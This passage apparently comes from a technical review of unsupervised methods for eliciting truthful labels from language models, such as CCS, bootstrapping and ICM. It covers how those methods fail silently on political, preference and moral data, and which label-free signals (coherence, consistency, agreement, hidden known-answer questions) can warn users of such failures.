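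The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely learned to distinguish math from politics. Bootstrapping ranked the math solutions well, but Canavan and colleagues' shorter account explains that it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. They acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the two kinds of text caused some of the failures. A more natural test would take all the questions from one subject, for example by mixing settled and unsettled questions in medicine.

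The supervised ceilings had an advantage because they learned from examples in which the political statements had a target of 0.5 or the label "indeterminate". A probe trained this way could do well just by recognizing political text, so its success doesn't show that the model represents whether a question has an answer.

Overconfidence comes partly from the objectives. The right response to a question with no answer is to give both probabilities as 0.5, but among pairs that add up to 1, that pair has the highest CCS confidence loss. ICM was not in this test, but it has to label every item "True" or "False", and a model could apply the rule "liberal answers are true" throughout a dataset. A third label for "indeterminate" might help, as long as the search didn't then give it to every item.

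Relative confidence needs to be read alongside AUROC, because a method that scored the math solutions at random would still have a relative confidence of 100% if it gave every political statement the average math score.

Political statements cover claims about values but not factual questions that are too hard for the model. An evaluator could test such questions with definite facts that the model cannot know, such as "Flip 37 came up heads" for a series of recorded but unpublished coin flips. The ideal probability is 50% for every flip, so a wide spread in the scores would show false confidence.

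### Hidden preferences and contested values

ICM can also return a complete set of labels for a task it has no way of solving. Wen and colleagues imagined a user who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and counted that poem as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM was no more accurate than random guessing, as the researchers had expected.

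Even with chance accuracy, ICM may have sorted the poems by some ordinary idea of quality, with labels that predicted one another very well. A user would then see a sensible ranking and could discover the failure only by comparing it with their own preference. If ICM's score was as high here as on tasks where it succeeded, that would be direct evidence that the score can't be used to detect this kind of failure.

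Moral judgments are hard to label for a different reason, because people disagree about them. Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to samples from two large collections of crowdsourced judgments. Norm Bank records what participants thought about everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with at least 81% of these judgments on each of four models. The other collection, ETHICS, groups its scenarios by moral theory. With Mistral 7B, ICM raised accuracy from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which experience was more pleasant.

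ETHICS uses English-speaking annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain, requires broad agreement among them, and excludes ambiguous scenarios. A high score therefore means that ICM can predict what most such annotators think about fairly clear cases. A developer may want exactly that but, as with Alpaca, the score can't show that the model knows anything the annotators don't.

Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to infer how Democrats, Republicans and Independents would answer survey questions, then gave the inferred labels to a chat model as examples. The model predicted the groups' answers to other questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples had the groups' real answers. The same pretrained model can evidently produce several sets of mutually predictable answers to political questions, depending on which group the prompt names. Where the groups disagree,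 high coherence is not evidence of which one is right. If the prompt names no group, the result depends on which view is most salient in the model.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They used 8,094 statements that combine a human right with a group of people, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted an error whenever a model did not affirm one. The average error rate was 12.0% for pretrained models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. But every statement affirms a right, so a method that labeled everything "True" would make no errors. ICM is known to give every item the same label in some conditions, particularly without a consistency rule. Adding the negation of each statement to the benchmark would reveal this failure. Some statements are also ambiguous, since a model that supports the right might still reject "women have the right to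 equal pay" as a description of the law in some countries.

### Warning signs that need no labels

Canavan and colleagues call failures like these silent, because a user without labels may not notice them. The user could still look for signs of failure in measures that don't require labels, such as the method's loss, the coherence of its answers, or its agreement with other methods.

The sun poems show why no such signal can guarantee accuracy. Suppose a second user always prefers the poem that doesn't mention the sun. The model, poems and prompt are the same for both users, so ICM returns the same labels and every label-free signal has the same value, but the two users' correct labels are opposite. A signal can at best correlate with accuracy on a certain kind of task. The user needs labeled tasks to establish that correlation, and then has to hope it also holds on the unlabeled task.

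The method's own objective has been a poor indicator of failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probe had a very low loss even though it was detecting the word "not", and in He and colleagues' experiments, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. A high loss is more informative because it shows that the search has not found even a consistent feature.

Qiu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why coherence should matter, and their result also shows its limits. Their measure of coherence is the logarithm of a set of answers' joint probability. With base 2, a set with coherence −L takes about L bits to describe, so more coherent answers have shorter descriptions. Suppose that an evaluator has correct labels for N questions drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all the questions by at most

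√[(2L + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

A very coherent set of answers might have L = 20, which means that the model gives it a probability of about one in a million. If δ is 5%, the bound is about 15 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 48 points with 100. With no labels, there is no bound. Coherence makes it safer to generalize from a measured accuracy, but measuring that accuracy still requires labels.

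In practice, coherence may still be a useful clue to truthfulness. In preliminary experiments by Qiu and colleagues, coherence-based measures tracked truthfulness better than a language model judge did. They recommend precautions such as early stopping, because optimizing too hard for coherence can do harm.

Mahbub and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether higher coherence means higher accuracy. For the three countries whose survey answers ICM predicted worst (Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain), they supplied the real answers to four questions whose labels the model found hardest to predict, then ran ICM again. Accuracy on other questions rose in all three cases, by 33 points for Nigeria, but coherence fell, so a user who trusted coherence would have rejected the corrections. However, when they compared three ways of choosing which questions to ask people about, higher coherence mostly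 went with higher accuracy. Coherence may therefore be more useful for comparing runs with the same number of fixed labels than for judging whether a correction helped. This pattern is tentative because the experiments used only a few human labels and one random seed.

The same experiment suggests that confidence in individual labels is better used to decide which labels to check. For Nigeria, asking people about the least predictable labels led to 70% accuracy, compared with 42% when the questions were chosen at random. Checking low-confidence labels won't reveal errors the model is confident about, such as the liberal answers that bootstrapping classified as correct.

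Logical consistency is another possible sign that elicitation has worked. Mahbub and colleagues asked models to judge two opposite answers separately and checked whether they accepted exactly one. Models given ICM's labels passed this check more often than models given the groups' real answers, although the two were about equally accurate. On the questions about countries, the zero-shot model was highly consistent but inaccurate. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgments are right, though failing it proves that at least one is wrong.

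The most encouraging result comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and Sudhir (2024) measure inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a forecaster gives both major parties a 60% chance of winning the US presidency, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. Paleka and Sudhir found that these measures, which can be computed immediately, correlated with forecasters' Brier scores once the events were settled. They also released a set of consistency questions that will resolve in 2028.

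This is the right way to decide whether to trust a label-free signal: check whether it predicts accuracy measured later. But the correlation may not carry over to unsupervised elicitation. An ordinary forecaster has to understand the world fairly well to be consistent about it, whereas CCS and ICM search for consistency directly and can find it in a feature that has nothing to do with truth. Finding out whether the correlation holds there would require repeating the study with answers from these methods.

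Agreement between methods has a similar weakness, because different methods applied to one model can all pick up the same salient feature. When Canavan and colleagues tested methods on the factual correctness of political statements, all except the ensembles of principal components mainly followed political leaning. A user looking for consensus would probably have discarded those ensembles. Disagreement is more useful as a warning, whether it is between methods or between two runs of one method.

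Some human checking therefore seems unavoidable. Wen and colleagues expect that people will have to verify that a model interprets its instructions as intended. The test for their Claude assistant was approval by another model, which is a weak substitute for human checking if both models share a misunderstanding.

As a safeguard, evaluators can hide questions with known answers among the unlabeled ones. With 200 hidden questions, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% would be obvious, but a fall to 87% could easily be chance. The hidden questions have to closely resemble the rest, because a method could treat easy, checkable questions differently from the unlabeled ones, just as CCS learned to separate math from politics. Some should also be questions that most people get wrong but whose answers are known from records, proofs or later events. Otherwise, evaluators would not notice if the method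 had switched to reporting what people believe.
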